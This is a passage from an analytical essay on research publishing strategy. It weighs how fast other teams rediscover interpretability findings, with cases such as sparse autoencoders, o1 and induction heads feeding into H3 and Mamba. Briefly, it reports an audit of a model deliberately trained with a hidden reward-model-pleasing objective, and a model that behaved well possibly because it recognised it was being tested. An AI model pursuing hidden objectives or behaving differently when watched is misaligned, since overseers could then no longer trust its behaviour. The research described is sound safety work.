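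Anthropic's paper argues against trying to train superposition away, an argument that Cunningham's paper doesn't make. Cunningham's paper tests which features matter for a particular task, and nothing in Anthropic's closely matches those tests. If Anthropic had kept its paper private, readers would still have had a working autoencoder from Cunningham's, but other teams might have spent months trying to train superposition away. Negative results like this may be especially unlikely to be rediscovered, because a team that fails often moves on without publishing.

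Some larger findings also seem to have been made by only one team. Anthropic described induction heads in 2021 and studied them in detail in 2022, and no other team is known to have found them independently. Another example is the circuit that a Redwood Research team found in GPT-2 for working out who receives something in a sentence. But once these findings were published, other researchers could read about them and had no reason to find them again. The lack of an independent discovery shows that nobody else was about to publish, but another team might still have made the same finding within a few years.

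### Findings that repeated older work

Sometimes an earlier version of a finding had been published years before. Cunningham's team and Anthropic both cited work on dictionary learning from long before 2022. Faruqui and colleagues, and later Arora and colleagues, had used sparse coding to find structure in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Subramanian and colleagues had done so with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) traces the underlying mathematics back further, to compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from fewer measurements than are normally needed.

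The 2023 papers went beyond this work. According to Bricken and colleagues, Yun's team had looked for fewer features than the activations had dimensions, while superposition implies there are more. Even so, most of the ingredients had been public for years before anyone combined them this way. Anthropic's work on superposition seems to have supplied the missing reason to try, by explaining why a network might contain many hidden, rarely active features.

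A paper can be available for years without reaching the people who could use it, as happened with the translated Soviet reports of the radiation belt. If a withheld result would also have gone unread, the team delayed those people much less by withholding it than a reader would infer from the publication dates.

Stephen Casper made a related criticism in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), arguing that interpretability researchers concerned with AI safety were isolated from the rest of machine learning and had reinvented or renamed ideas that already existed there. Work on superposition, for example, overlapped with earlier research on disentanglement, which tries to make each part of a network represent one thing.

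Bricken and colleagues gave a good reply to that example. They pointed out that disentanglement usually looks for as many factors as there are dimensions and tries to give each factor its own dimension. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so separating features this way during training would mean discarding many of them. The two research programmes share a problem, but an engineer who knew only the work on disentanglement would not have had Anthropic's result.

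The broader criticism still affects the decision to publish. If a safety team has reinvented something from another field, capabilities researchers may already know it under a different name, in which case keeping it secret achieves nothing. The team can check by searching the older literature, which is much easier than guessing what competitors are working on. However, reinvention does not prove that ideas are rediscovered quickly, since the second discovery may come ten years after the first.

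### Which pairs people notice

Nobody appears to have counted systematically how often interpretability teams make the same finding. The six cases in the table are known mainly because their authors mentioned each other, usually in a paragraph on related work. A finding made by only one team produces no such mention, so these cases cannot give a rate of rediscovery. Merton's list of more than 260 could not give one for the same reason.

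Selection also makes the gaps look short. If a second team finishes two weeks after the first, people call its paper concurrent. If it finishes two years later, it will normally have read the first paper, and people call its work a follow-up. Suppose a second team would take 12 months on average to reach a finding, at a constant rate, and people count papers as concurrent only if they appear within three months of each other. About 22% of findings would then have a concurrent paper, with an average gap of 1.4 months. If the second team would take 36 months on average, only 8% would have one, but the average gap would be 1.5 months. It would be hard to tell these two cases apart from the gaps alone, even though the average wait is three times as long in the second.

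It would be useful to know what share of interpretability findings more than one team reached. To estimate this, someone could list all the findings from one year, choose a hundred at random, and search for equivalent work that began before the original became public. For each match, they would also have to record what both teams had read. Deciding which findings are equivalent would be difficult, as it is for function vectors and task vectors, so at least two people should judge this separately.

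Authors' own descriptions would help, but they shouldn't settle the matter. A team has some reason to call another paper concurrent, since readers and reviewers expect less comparison with concurrent work. Descriptions also depend on which work a paper is compared with, so two different descriptions of the same paper can both be correct. Turner and colleagues described Liu and colleagues' work on "in-context vectors" as following their own, while *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* classes it as concurrent with function vectors.

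### What a second discovery adds

A second discovery can still be worth publishing, because it tests the first. Huben called the two sparse autoencoder projects "a form of replication". They used different models and layers, so their agreement made it less likely that the method worked only in one setting. Bricken and colleagues also found features for German text and capitalised titles, similar to ones that Logan Smith, a member of Cunningham's team, had reported earlier.

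Anthropic also compared features from two transformers it had trained from different random starting points. The typical feature in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. This suggests that the features were not just accidents of a single training run.

Two teams that use the same method can make the same mistake. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar scores on standard quality measures for trained transformers and for ones with random weights, which had learned nothing. High scores from two teams are therefore weak evidence that their features reflect what a model has learned. Tests that change the model's behaviour, such as holding a feature for Arabic text at a high value, are more convincing.

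Agreement between teams is stronger evidence when their methods differ, because an error in one method is unlikely to produce the same result in the other. Soligo's team found a direction for misalignment by comparing average activations in an open model, and OpenAI found features for misalignment using sparse autoencoders in GPT-4o.

Replication can provide much of this checking without an independent discovery. Goodfire, an interpretability company, largely followed Anthropic's published method when it replicated the circuit-tracing work. But a replicating team knows what result to expect, which makes it easier to stop adjusting the settings as soon as that result appears. Cunningham's team had less opportunity to do this because it had chosen most of its settings before it could see Anthropic's features.

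## How fast other machine-learning teams and AI agents reach the same result

Machine-learning teams finish similar work at about the same time so often that the large conferences have rules for it. Reviewers normally expect authors to compare their results with earlier ones, which would be unfair if the earlier paper came out a week before the submission deadline. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* therefore doesn't require authors to discuss work that became public less than two months before the full-paper deadline. Reviewers should treat such work as independent unless the two papers share an author. ICML's 2026 deadline was 28 January, so the window began in late November 2025. NeurIPS (2026), ICLR and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) have similar rules.

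| Conference | Papers that count as concurrent | What authors still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Public less than two months before the deadline | Cite any work that significantly influenced them |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Online after 1 March 2026 | Cite and discuss the work, and compare results where feasible |
| ICLR 2026 | Published at a peer-reviewed venue on or after 24 July 2025, two months before the deadline | No comparison required, and none with papers that are only on arXiv |
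| ACL | Appeared less than three months before the deadline | No detailed comparison that needs extra experiments or in-depth analysis |

These windows are conventions about fairness and aren't based on data about how long a second team takes to reach the same result. ICLR doesn't require teams to compare their work with papers outside peer-reviewed venues, even a preprint that has been on arXiv for three years, because they may not know about them.

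The windows don't separate rediscovery from copying either. A team could read a preprint seven weeks before the ICML deadline, repeat the experiments on another model, and submit the result as concurrent work. That would break the rule on citing influences, but reviewers would be unlikely to notice. NeurIPS counts any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, whatever its date, and looks more closely at submissions that are very similar to recent papers.

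A count of concurrent papers under these rules depends partly on the length of the window. At a rediscovery rate of one a year, the same field would look over 40% more crowded under ACL's three-month window than under ICML's two-month one.

### Reasoning models after o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Its performance improved with more of this training and more time to reason. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored answers. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

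A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies published methods for training comparable models, DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-R1* and Moonshot AI in *Kimi k1.5*.

DeepSeek gave a model problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and each answer i earned a reward rᵢ, mainly for being correct. DeepSeek then calculated the advantage of each answer over the rest of its group:

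Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one answer in four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely.

This method alone raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek-R1, which had further stages of training, scored 79.8%, about the same as o1. Moonshot's method also compared each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. Neither company used the more elaborate techniques that many outsiders had suspected were behind o1, such as searching through a tree of possible reasoning steps.

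In late January, Mark Chen of OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He was in a position to know, but outsiders could not check how closely the two methods matched because OpenAI had kept its method secret.

The rivals took four months once they knew that the approach worked, and they would probably have taken longer without that knowledge. Suppose a company has ten plausible ways to improve a model's reasoning, only one of them works, and each takes two months to try. If the company tries them in random order, it finds the right one after 11 months on average. If a competitor's announcement rules out eight of the others, the average falls to three months. A company will also spend far more on an approach that it has seen succeed, and without the announcement it might not have started looking.

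The o1 announcement therefore influenced both January papers. DeepSeek and Moonshot published them on the same day, so neither had read the other's, but both had seen o1.

Other teams already had related work under way when OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek had published its way of comparing answers within a group that February. The Allen Institute for AI published a method that rewarded checkable answers in November, and had probably started on it before o1 came out. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model the same month, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. With so much already in progress, the wait without o1 would have been longer than four months, but perhaps not by years.

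Events before the announcement give a rough idea of that longer wait. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve certain mathematical problems, and in July 2024 it reported on a reasoning project now called Strawberry. If OpenAI had the main idea by the time of the first report, about 14 months passed before anyone else published a comparable method. This estimate is weak because outsiders don't know what OpenAI understood in 2023, and the news reports gave rivals a hint about where to look.

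The o1 case suggests that keeping an interpretability method private achieves much less if the team announces the result. If a team says it has found a way to halve the cost of training, every large company has a reason to search for the method and some idea of where to begin, even without details. OpenAI had to reveal o1's abilities to sell it, but a research team can often say nothing. Companies also had an unusually strong commercial reason to match o1, and most interpretability findings would attract far less effort.

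### Catching up in performance

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. That is close to the gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1, but a lag in performance doesn't measure how long it takes to rediscover an idea.

An open model can match a closed model's score without its developers discovering the closed company's idea, for example by using more training data or a different architecture. They can also train it on the closed model's outputs. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, copying would account for part of DeepSeek's performance.

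The lag can also be longer than the time needed to rediscover an idea. A developer might work out a closed company's method in one month and then need three more to get enough chips and train a model. Measuring the lag by release dates adds further error, because one company may test a finished model for months while another releases its own immediately.

A short lag between companies in model performance matters mainly for estimating how much publishing a finding would speed up capabilities. A safety team that needs to know how a model represents deception can't learn this from a rival model's high score, so publication could give the team that knowledge years sooner, even if companies match each other's performance within a few months.

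### Four teams and one hidden objective

In historical cases it is usually unclear when each team started and what it already knew. An experiment can control both.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever its training data indicated reward models would rate highly. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training. The data included invented documents describing supposed flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.

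Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal its behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

All three teams with full access succeeded, which is good evidence that separate teams can quickly reach the same finding about one model when they have the same access and the same question. But three teams is a small sample. If each had only a 50% chance of success, all three would still succeed one time in eight. Only one team lacked the weights and data, so its failure might have been due to bad luck or a poor choice of prompts.

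The teams also had an advantage that other researchers would lack. Their exercise was built around a hidden objective, so they knew which model to examine and had good reason to keep looking. If one team had noticed the same behaviour by accident in an ordinary model and kept quiet, the others might have spent those three days on something else.

### AI agents with unpublished research questions

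AI agents are language models that can run programs and work on a task for hours or days. They could shorten rediscovery times by doing much of the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could answer questions from two papers that were not yet public, so that the agents could not look up the answers.

Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the structure of language models' personas and how well people can control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables starts receiving a different kind of data. The original authors wrote the agents' questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running costs, separate credit for experiments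 and full web access.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing environments, but had not made substantial progress on either question. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators beforehand how likely a weak acceptance or better was, and the median answer was 30%.

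Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early approaches, so the agents seem to have rediscovered the starting ideas quickly. The agents then abandoned those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent studying tables rejected six approaches to building a detector within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, though 110 hours remained before its original deadline.

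The persona agent produced one result that its grader found potentially interesting. Training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not cause misbehaviour in other areas, which is relevant to research on emergent misalignment. The result was a minor by-product, but it suggests that an agent may find things its human counterparts were not looking for.

To check whether a better model or better software would do more, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents. This agent improved on the first two by using a real dataset in which the data had changed, but it too ended with a negative result based on experiments that were too small. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the first two agents left more than half of theirs unspent.

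Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. The core team disclosed that it thinks runaway progress from AI improving itself is unlikely to be imminent, and it released the reviews so that others could check the judgements. The agents had six days, whereas the original authors had worked on their questions for months. More time might have helped, but neither of the first two agents used all the time and money it had.

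The experiment made rediscovery easier in one respect by giving the agents the research question, which a team that withholds a finding usually withholds too. Knowing what to ask may be a large part of the team's head start, as in the history of public-key cryptography.

### Automated researchers and 28 human experts

Agents did much better when their attempts were scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. Agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

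The score combined three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect has closed half the gap. These results were then combined across benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another has an arithmetic mean of 26% but a geometric mean of 10%. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

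For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems. They averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average.

The humans were at a serious disadvantage because they could not see how an idea scored and then improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods have random errors in their scores, the highest score will on average be more than two and a half standard errors too high. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not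 treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for humans to refine.

Agents can also outperform the humans' ideas without coming up with those ideas themselves. Estimating rediscovery requires knowing whether they came up with any of them, which the experiment did not record. It did record how often agents chose the same method as each other. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones.

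Those figures are weak evidence that agents independently rediscover methods almost every time, because all the agents ran on the same model, read the same survey of earlier research and could see and copy each other's results on a shared forum during the run. Their usual method for sycophancy built on a paper from 2023, so they started from shared earlier work, as the human teams in interpretability did.

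The agents produced more novel methods when the researchers required them to. In two extra runs, an agent could use only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. In an open-ended test of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So agents may be able to reach unusual findings, but they seldom do so unless someone asks for novelty, and a language model's novelty score is a rough measure.

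Published research seems to have helped the agents. They closed 29.4% of the gap on sycophancy when they had the survey of earlier work and 20.7% when they didn't. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, agents will be slower to reach a finding when the papers leading up to it are also private.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after full safety training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. It was optimising for that same audit, which covered only the ten problems, so the released model may be safer in ways the audit missed. Sonnet 5 still came close to Anthropic's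 score with a much simpler method, which makes this another case of catching up in performance without rediscovering the original method.

### Whether agents are shortening rediscovery times

None of these experiments timed how long agents take to reach a finding that someone is withholding. Kirgis and colleagues measured whether agents could produce good papers on two questions, and Chen and colleagues measured how fast agents could raise a score. Agents are probably making rediscovery faster for some findings, but this is an inference from such results, and the size of the effect is unknown.

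Even if agents make engineering much faster, the whole project may speed up much less. Suppose a rediscovery takes eight months: two to arrive at the question, four to build and run the experiments, and two to work out what the results mean. If agents build and run the experiments ten times faster and nothing else changes, the project still takes 4.4 months. The agents in the study of unpublished papers were good at building and running experiments but poor at judging results.

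AI agents should save the most time on problems where a simple score shows whether they are succeeding. Improving a sparse autoencoder is partly such a problem, because the training objective is already a score. The researchers who developed the idea of superposition had no such score to guide them. A team that withholds a better way to train autoencoders should therefore expect a shorter lead than it would have had a few years ago, but a team that withholds a surprising new explanation has less reason to expect its lead to be shorter.

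Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated work on these tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. An agent might produce an apparent rediscovery that is wrong, and a count of similar papers would include it. Even if the agent were right, its owners might not trust the result enough to use it until someone had checked it.

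Agents also make it cheap to try many more approaches. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. But agents based on the same model are not as good as the same number of independent teams, because they may all make the same choice. Suppose a finding requires an unusual approach that each agent has a 10% chance of trying. If 20 agents choose independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 88%. If they all make the same choice, the chance is still 10%. The agents working on sycophancy were closer to the second case, since nearly all of them picked the same method.

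The effect on the decision to publish depends on whether agents' discoveries become public. Take the earlier example of a small safety group that gains more lead time from publication than a large company does. Suppose agents double the rates of discovery in two different ways:

| What agents change | Safety group's lead (months) | Company's lead (months) | Value of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
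| Nothing | 10 | 2 | +4 |
| The safety group and the company each make the finding twice as fast | 8.6 | 1.1 | +5.3 |
| The same, and other teams also publish it twice as fast | 5 | 1 | +2 |

In the second row, the company would soon have made the finding itself, so it gains less from reading it and publication becomes slightly more attractive. In the third row, everything arrives sooner, and the decision matters less. Large companies can afford to run more agents than small safety groups, so their rate may rise faster.

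Researchers could test this more directly by taking a model whose training data ends before a known finding, giving its agents only papers that predate the finding, and timing how long they take to reach it. Half of the agents would receive the question that led to the finding, and the other half only a general instruction to study the subject. The second group's times would be better evidence of how long others would take to reach a finding they don't suspect exists.

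## What published interpretability findings led to

A lead of several months matters only if somebody uses the finding. People who worry that capabilities researchers will use interpretability findings most often cite Anthropic's work on induction heads. Its consequences are fairly easy to trace because the researchers who used it explained how.

### What an induction head does

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an earlier layer copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of "sat" records that the previous word was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position that followed an earlier "cat", finds "sat", and makes "sat" more likely as the next word. This works for any pair of words, even a random pair that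 never appeared in training.

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They studied 34 transformers during training and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed at the same point in training when the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. The evidence was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones, and the researchers called it preliminary.

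### How H3 and Hyena used the finding

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model avoids these comparisons. It reads the text in order and keeps a summary x of fixed size, which it updates with each input u to produce an output y:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ.

The compute needed to train a state space model on a text of N tokens grows in proportion to N log N. Doubling the length from about 32,000 tokens to 64,000 therefore takes about 2.1 times as much compute instead of four times. In 2022, however, state space models still predicted language worse than transformers.

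Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two toy tasks inspired by the induction heads paper. In one, a model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker. In the other, associative recall, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and had to answer "2". Attention solved both, but the state space models S4D and GSS did not. The team then designed a new layer, H3, to solve both tasks.

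H3 makes three versions of its input, Q, K and V, and combines two state space models by multiplication:

output = Q ⊙ diag(shift(K) ⊙ V),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The "shift" model holds recent tokens, so when the layer reads "2" it still has the "a" that came before. The inner multiplication lets the "2" through because it followed "a". The "diag" model stores it for the rest of the text, and when "a" appears again, the outer multiplication releases it. This does much the same job as an induction head without comparing every pair of tokens.

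The table gives accuracy on the toy tasks for two-layer models, and perplexity (lower is better) on web text for models with about 125 million parameters.

| Design | Recall after a marker | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | Not given | Not given | 19.8 |
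| H3 with two attention layers | Not given | Not given | 19.6 |

The difference was larger on a harder version of associative recall. *H3* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2023), a blog post about the work, reports scores of 20% for S4D, 27% for GSS and 99% for H3 on strings of 40 symbols. The team also trained hybrids of H3 and attention with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The hybrids had lower perplexity than GPT-Neo, an open transformer, at each size the team could compare, and could generate text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

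In February 2023, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) introduced Hyena in *Hyena Hierarchy*, aiming to remove the last attention layers. They replaced the state space models with long convolutions, filters that can combine information from the whole text, and allowed more rounds of multiplication. They chose the design using tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less computation. It ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on 64,000. All the language tests used models with fewer than a billion parameters. Hazy Research (2023), the Stanford laboratory behind both designs, hoped that such models could eventually read millions or even a billion tokens at once.

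H3 appeared less than ten months after the induction heads paper, and Hyena about two months after H3.

### Whether the advance lasted

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post on publishing partly because of concern about H3. Some safety researchers saw H3 as the first real example of a capabilities externality previously discussed mostly in theory. One participant in the debate replied that earlier authors had also credited interpretability for capability advances, but that none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted with scaling. He didn't find this very reassuring, because a rare success could still have a very large effect.

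The doubts were justified for H3 and Hyena in their pure forms. In December 2023, Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang reported in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* on 17 language models that their Stanford group had trained. An attention model with 70 million parameters recalled earlier text better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. Poor recall explained more than 82% of the perplexity gap between attention and the newer designs.

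The toy tasks had been too easy, because they required recalling only one item, at a fixed place in the text, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols. Ordinary writing requires many recalls over varying distances. On a more realistic task, H3 and Hyena needed wider layers as the text grew longer, which used up some of the computation they were meant to save. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the designs could make up most of the shortfall by using attention only where a word had occurred before. The tests based on induction heads had exposed a real weakness, but passing them did not mean that H3 had fixed it.

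In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (2025), Arora, Rathi and colleagues again found large differences in associative recall between architectures. Only transformers and Based, a later design from the Zoology team, fully succeeded at it. Potts, a co-author of the 2025 paper, credits induction heads with helping to produce both H3 and Based.

Hyena's descendants are still used in genetics, where sequences are extremely long. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025) introduced StripedHyena 2, which mixes several kinds of convolution with attention. The Evo 2 genome models use it with 40 billion parameters, more than nine trillion tokens of training data and a context of a million tokens. The models described in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (October 2026) include HyenaDNA and a StripedHyena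 2 model.

Direct comparisons with transformers remain difficult. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) trained hybrids and full transformers with a billion parameters on genetic data. The transformers became unstable after about 10,000 steps, so their learning rate was cut to a tenth. This change could explain part of any difference in scores between the two designs.

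H3 also had a descendant in language modelling, Mamba. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, created it with Albert Gu in December 2023. Their paper describes Mamba's basic block as a combination of the H3 block and a standard part of the transformer, and includes a test based on induction heads. Within four months, AI21 Labs had released Jamba, a large language model that combined Mamba with attention. *HydraHead* (2026) cites a newer hybrid of Mamba and a transformer, Nemotron 3 Super, which is meant for AI agents.

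It is therefore no longer quite right that nothing influenced by induction heads persisted at scale. But these models kept some attention layers, and H3 was only one of several influences on the hybrids that companies now build. For example, *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) lists Qwen3.5-27B as a hybrid built around a layer called Gated DeltaNet, which combines gating from Mamba's successor with a way of correcting stored information. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) had proposed that correction method for language models a year before the induction heads paper. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites many other hybrids, but such a list can't show how much H3 influenced any of them.

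### Whether H3 needed the induction heads paper

The researchers who designed H3 were already working on state space models. Their laboratory had developed HiPPO and then S4. In Arize AI's interview with Fu and Dao, *Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3) and Language Modeling with State Space Models*, Fu said the laboratory had worked on such models "for a couple of years".

Other teams were close as well. GSS had already combined a state space model with multiplication, and Hazy Research says GSS inspired H3. Mega, BiGS and RWKV were also attempts to replace some or all of a transformer's attention. Dao told Arize AI that the multiplication dated back to older recurrent networks, and that his team had exchanged notes with others doing concurrent work.

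The associative recall task was older too. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) gave networks strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the right answer is 9. Fu and colleagues cite that paper as the source of the task, and Schlag's team had used similar retrieval tests in 2021 on a form of attention that needs less computation. Fu also had a practical reason to use toy tasks. They took minutes, while training a large model could take a week and cost more than a couple of graduate students could afford. Fu's team would probably have tried some test of recall even if Anthropic had never published.

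Anthropic's induction heads paper did give the team a reason to think this test mattered, because it suggested that the ability to recall symbols was behind most of what transformers learn from context. State space models have many weaknesses, and without the paper, a researcher who saw one of these models fail at recall might have moved on to something else. Guided by this finding, the team reduced the perplexity gap with transformers from 3.4 points for GSS to 0.4 for H3.

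The gain almost disappears in the hybrids, the models the team scaled up. With two attention layers added, GSS had a perplexity of 19.8 and H3 had 19.6. If the induction heads paper had stayed private, a team could have built a hybrid from GSS that was nearly as good, at least at this small size. The comparison might be different with billions of parameters, but it suggests the finding contributed less to the most successful models than their developers' acknowledgements imply.

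None of these sources estimates how much later H3 would have appeared without Anthropic's paper. The models, the test and several competing designs were already available, so a delay of months seems more likely than one of years. Mamba would have been delayed less than H3, because it also depended on later ideas that H3 didn't contain.

### Attention sinks and changes to model design

Potts gives other examples of analysis that improved models, including studies of attention sinks and outlier values. He also cites research on how transformers represent word order. By studying what models had learned, researchers identified the limits of giving each position in a text its own fixed label. The better schemes they found helped make very long contexts possible.

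An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention without being relevant. An attention head gives each earlier token i a score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the head has to assign weight even when no token is relevant. Most of that weight often goes to the first token, whatever it is. In September 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They found that models processing very long texts broke down once the first few tokens dropped out of memory, and that keeping four of them largely solved the problem.

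A designer can let a head do nothing by adding an extra term to the bottom of the fraction:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^b + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)).

Suppose three tokens each have a score of −3. The usual softmax formula gives each of them a third of the attention. Adding e^b to the formula's denominator, with b = 0, reduces each share to about 4%, so the head adds very little. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, learn a value of b for every head. Alibaba's Qwen team instead added a gate that can turn down a head's output. It published the method in May 2025 and used it in Qwen3-Next that September.

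These changes are better examples than H3 of analysis reaching large models, but the finding behind them did not depend on one team. In June 2023, researchers at Qualcomm had traced outlier values, activations so large that they make a model hard to compress, to heads that were learning to do nothing, and they too had proposed a gate. In July, the engineer Evan Miller drew on their work when he suggested adding 1 to the denominator, which is the formula above with b = 0. If Xiao's team had kept its paper private, both remedies would still have been public.

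In September 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues at Meta reported a similar problem in vision models. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* described how these models were storing information in unimportant patches of background. The researchers added spare tokens, called registers, to hold this information instead, and the models improved. So researchers working on different kinds of model had found closely related faults within about four months of each other.

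These teams mostly wanted to make models cheaper or more accurate, so they had reason to look for such faults themselves, and they had the models to do it. If a safety team had noticed an attention sink in 2023 and not published the finding, the later designs would probably have been delayed very little.

### From finding to use in safety work

In August 2025, Potts thought that safety gains had come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and careful software design. He wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to expose its weaknesses. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to become less reliable as the stakes rose.

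Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven weeks later, after an audit that did use interpretability. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might have depended on that recognition. Using sparse autoencoders and other methods, the auditors found internal representations connected with recognising artificial situations, then steered the model to suppress them. In some tests it then misbehaved more often. Behavioural tests alone could hardly have distinguished a well-behaved model from one that behaved well because it noticed the test. The audit still falls a little short of the success Potts was looking for, because the auditors measured a problem but did not fix it.

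Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, are now in everyday use. They can detect, for example, that a user is asking for help with an attack. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described linear probes in 2016. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* that its work had informed probes running in public versions of Gemini. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. However, probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, a serious fault that the researchers had to deal with first.

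The table compares how long each finding took to be used. Each date of use is the latest that first use could have happened, because a company may use a method privately before saying so.

| Finding | Published | Later use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | March 2022 | H3, a research design, December 2022 | Under 10 months |
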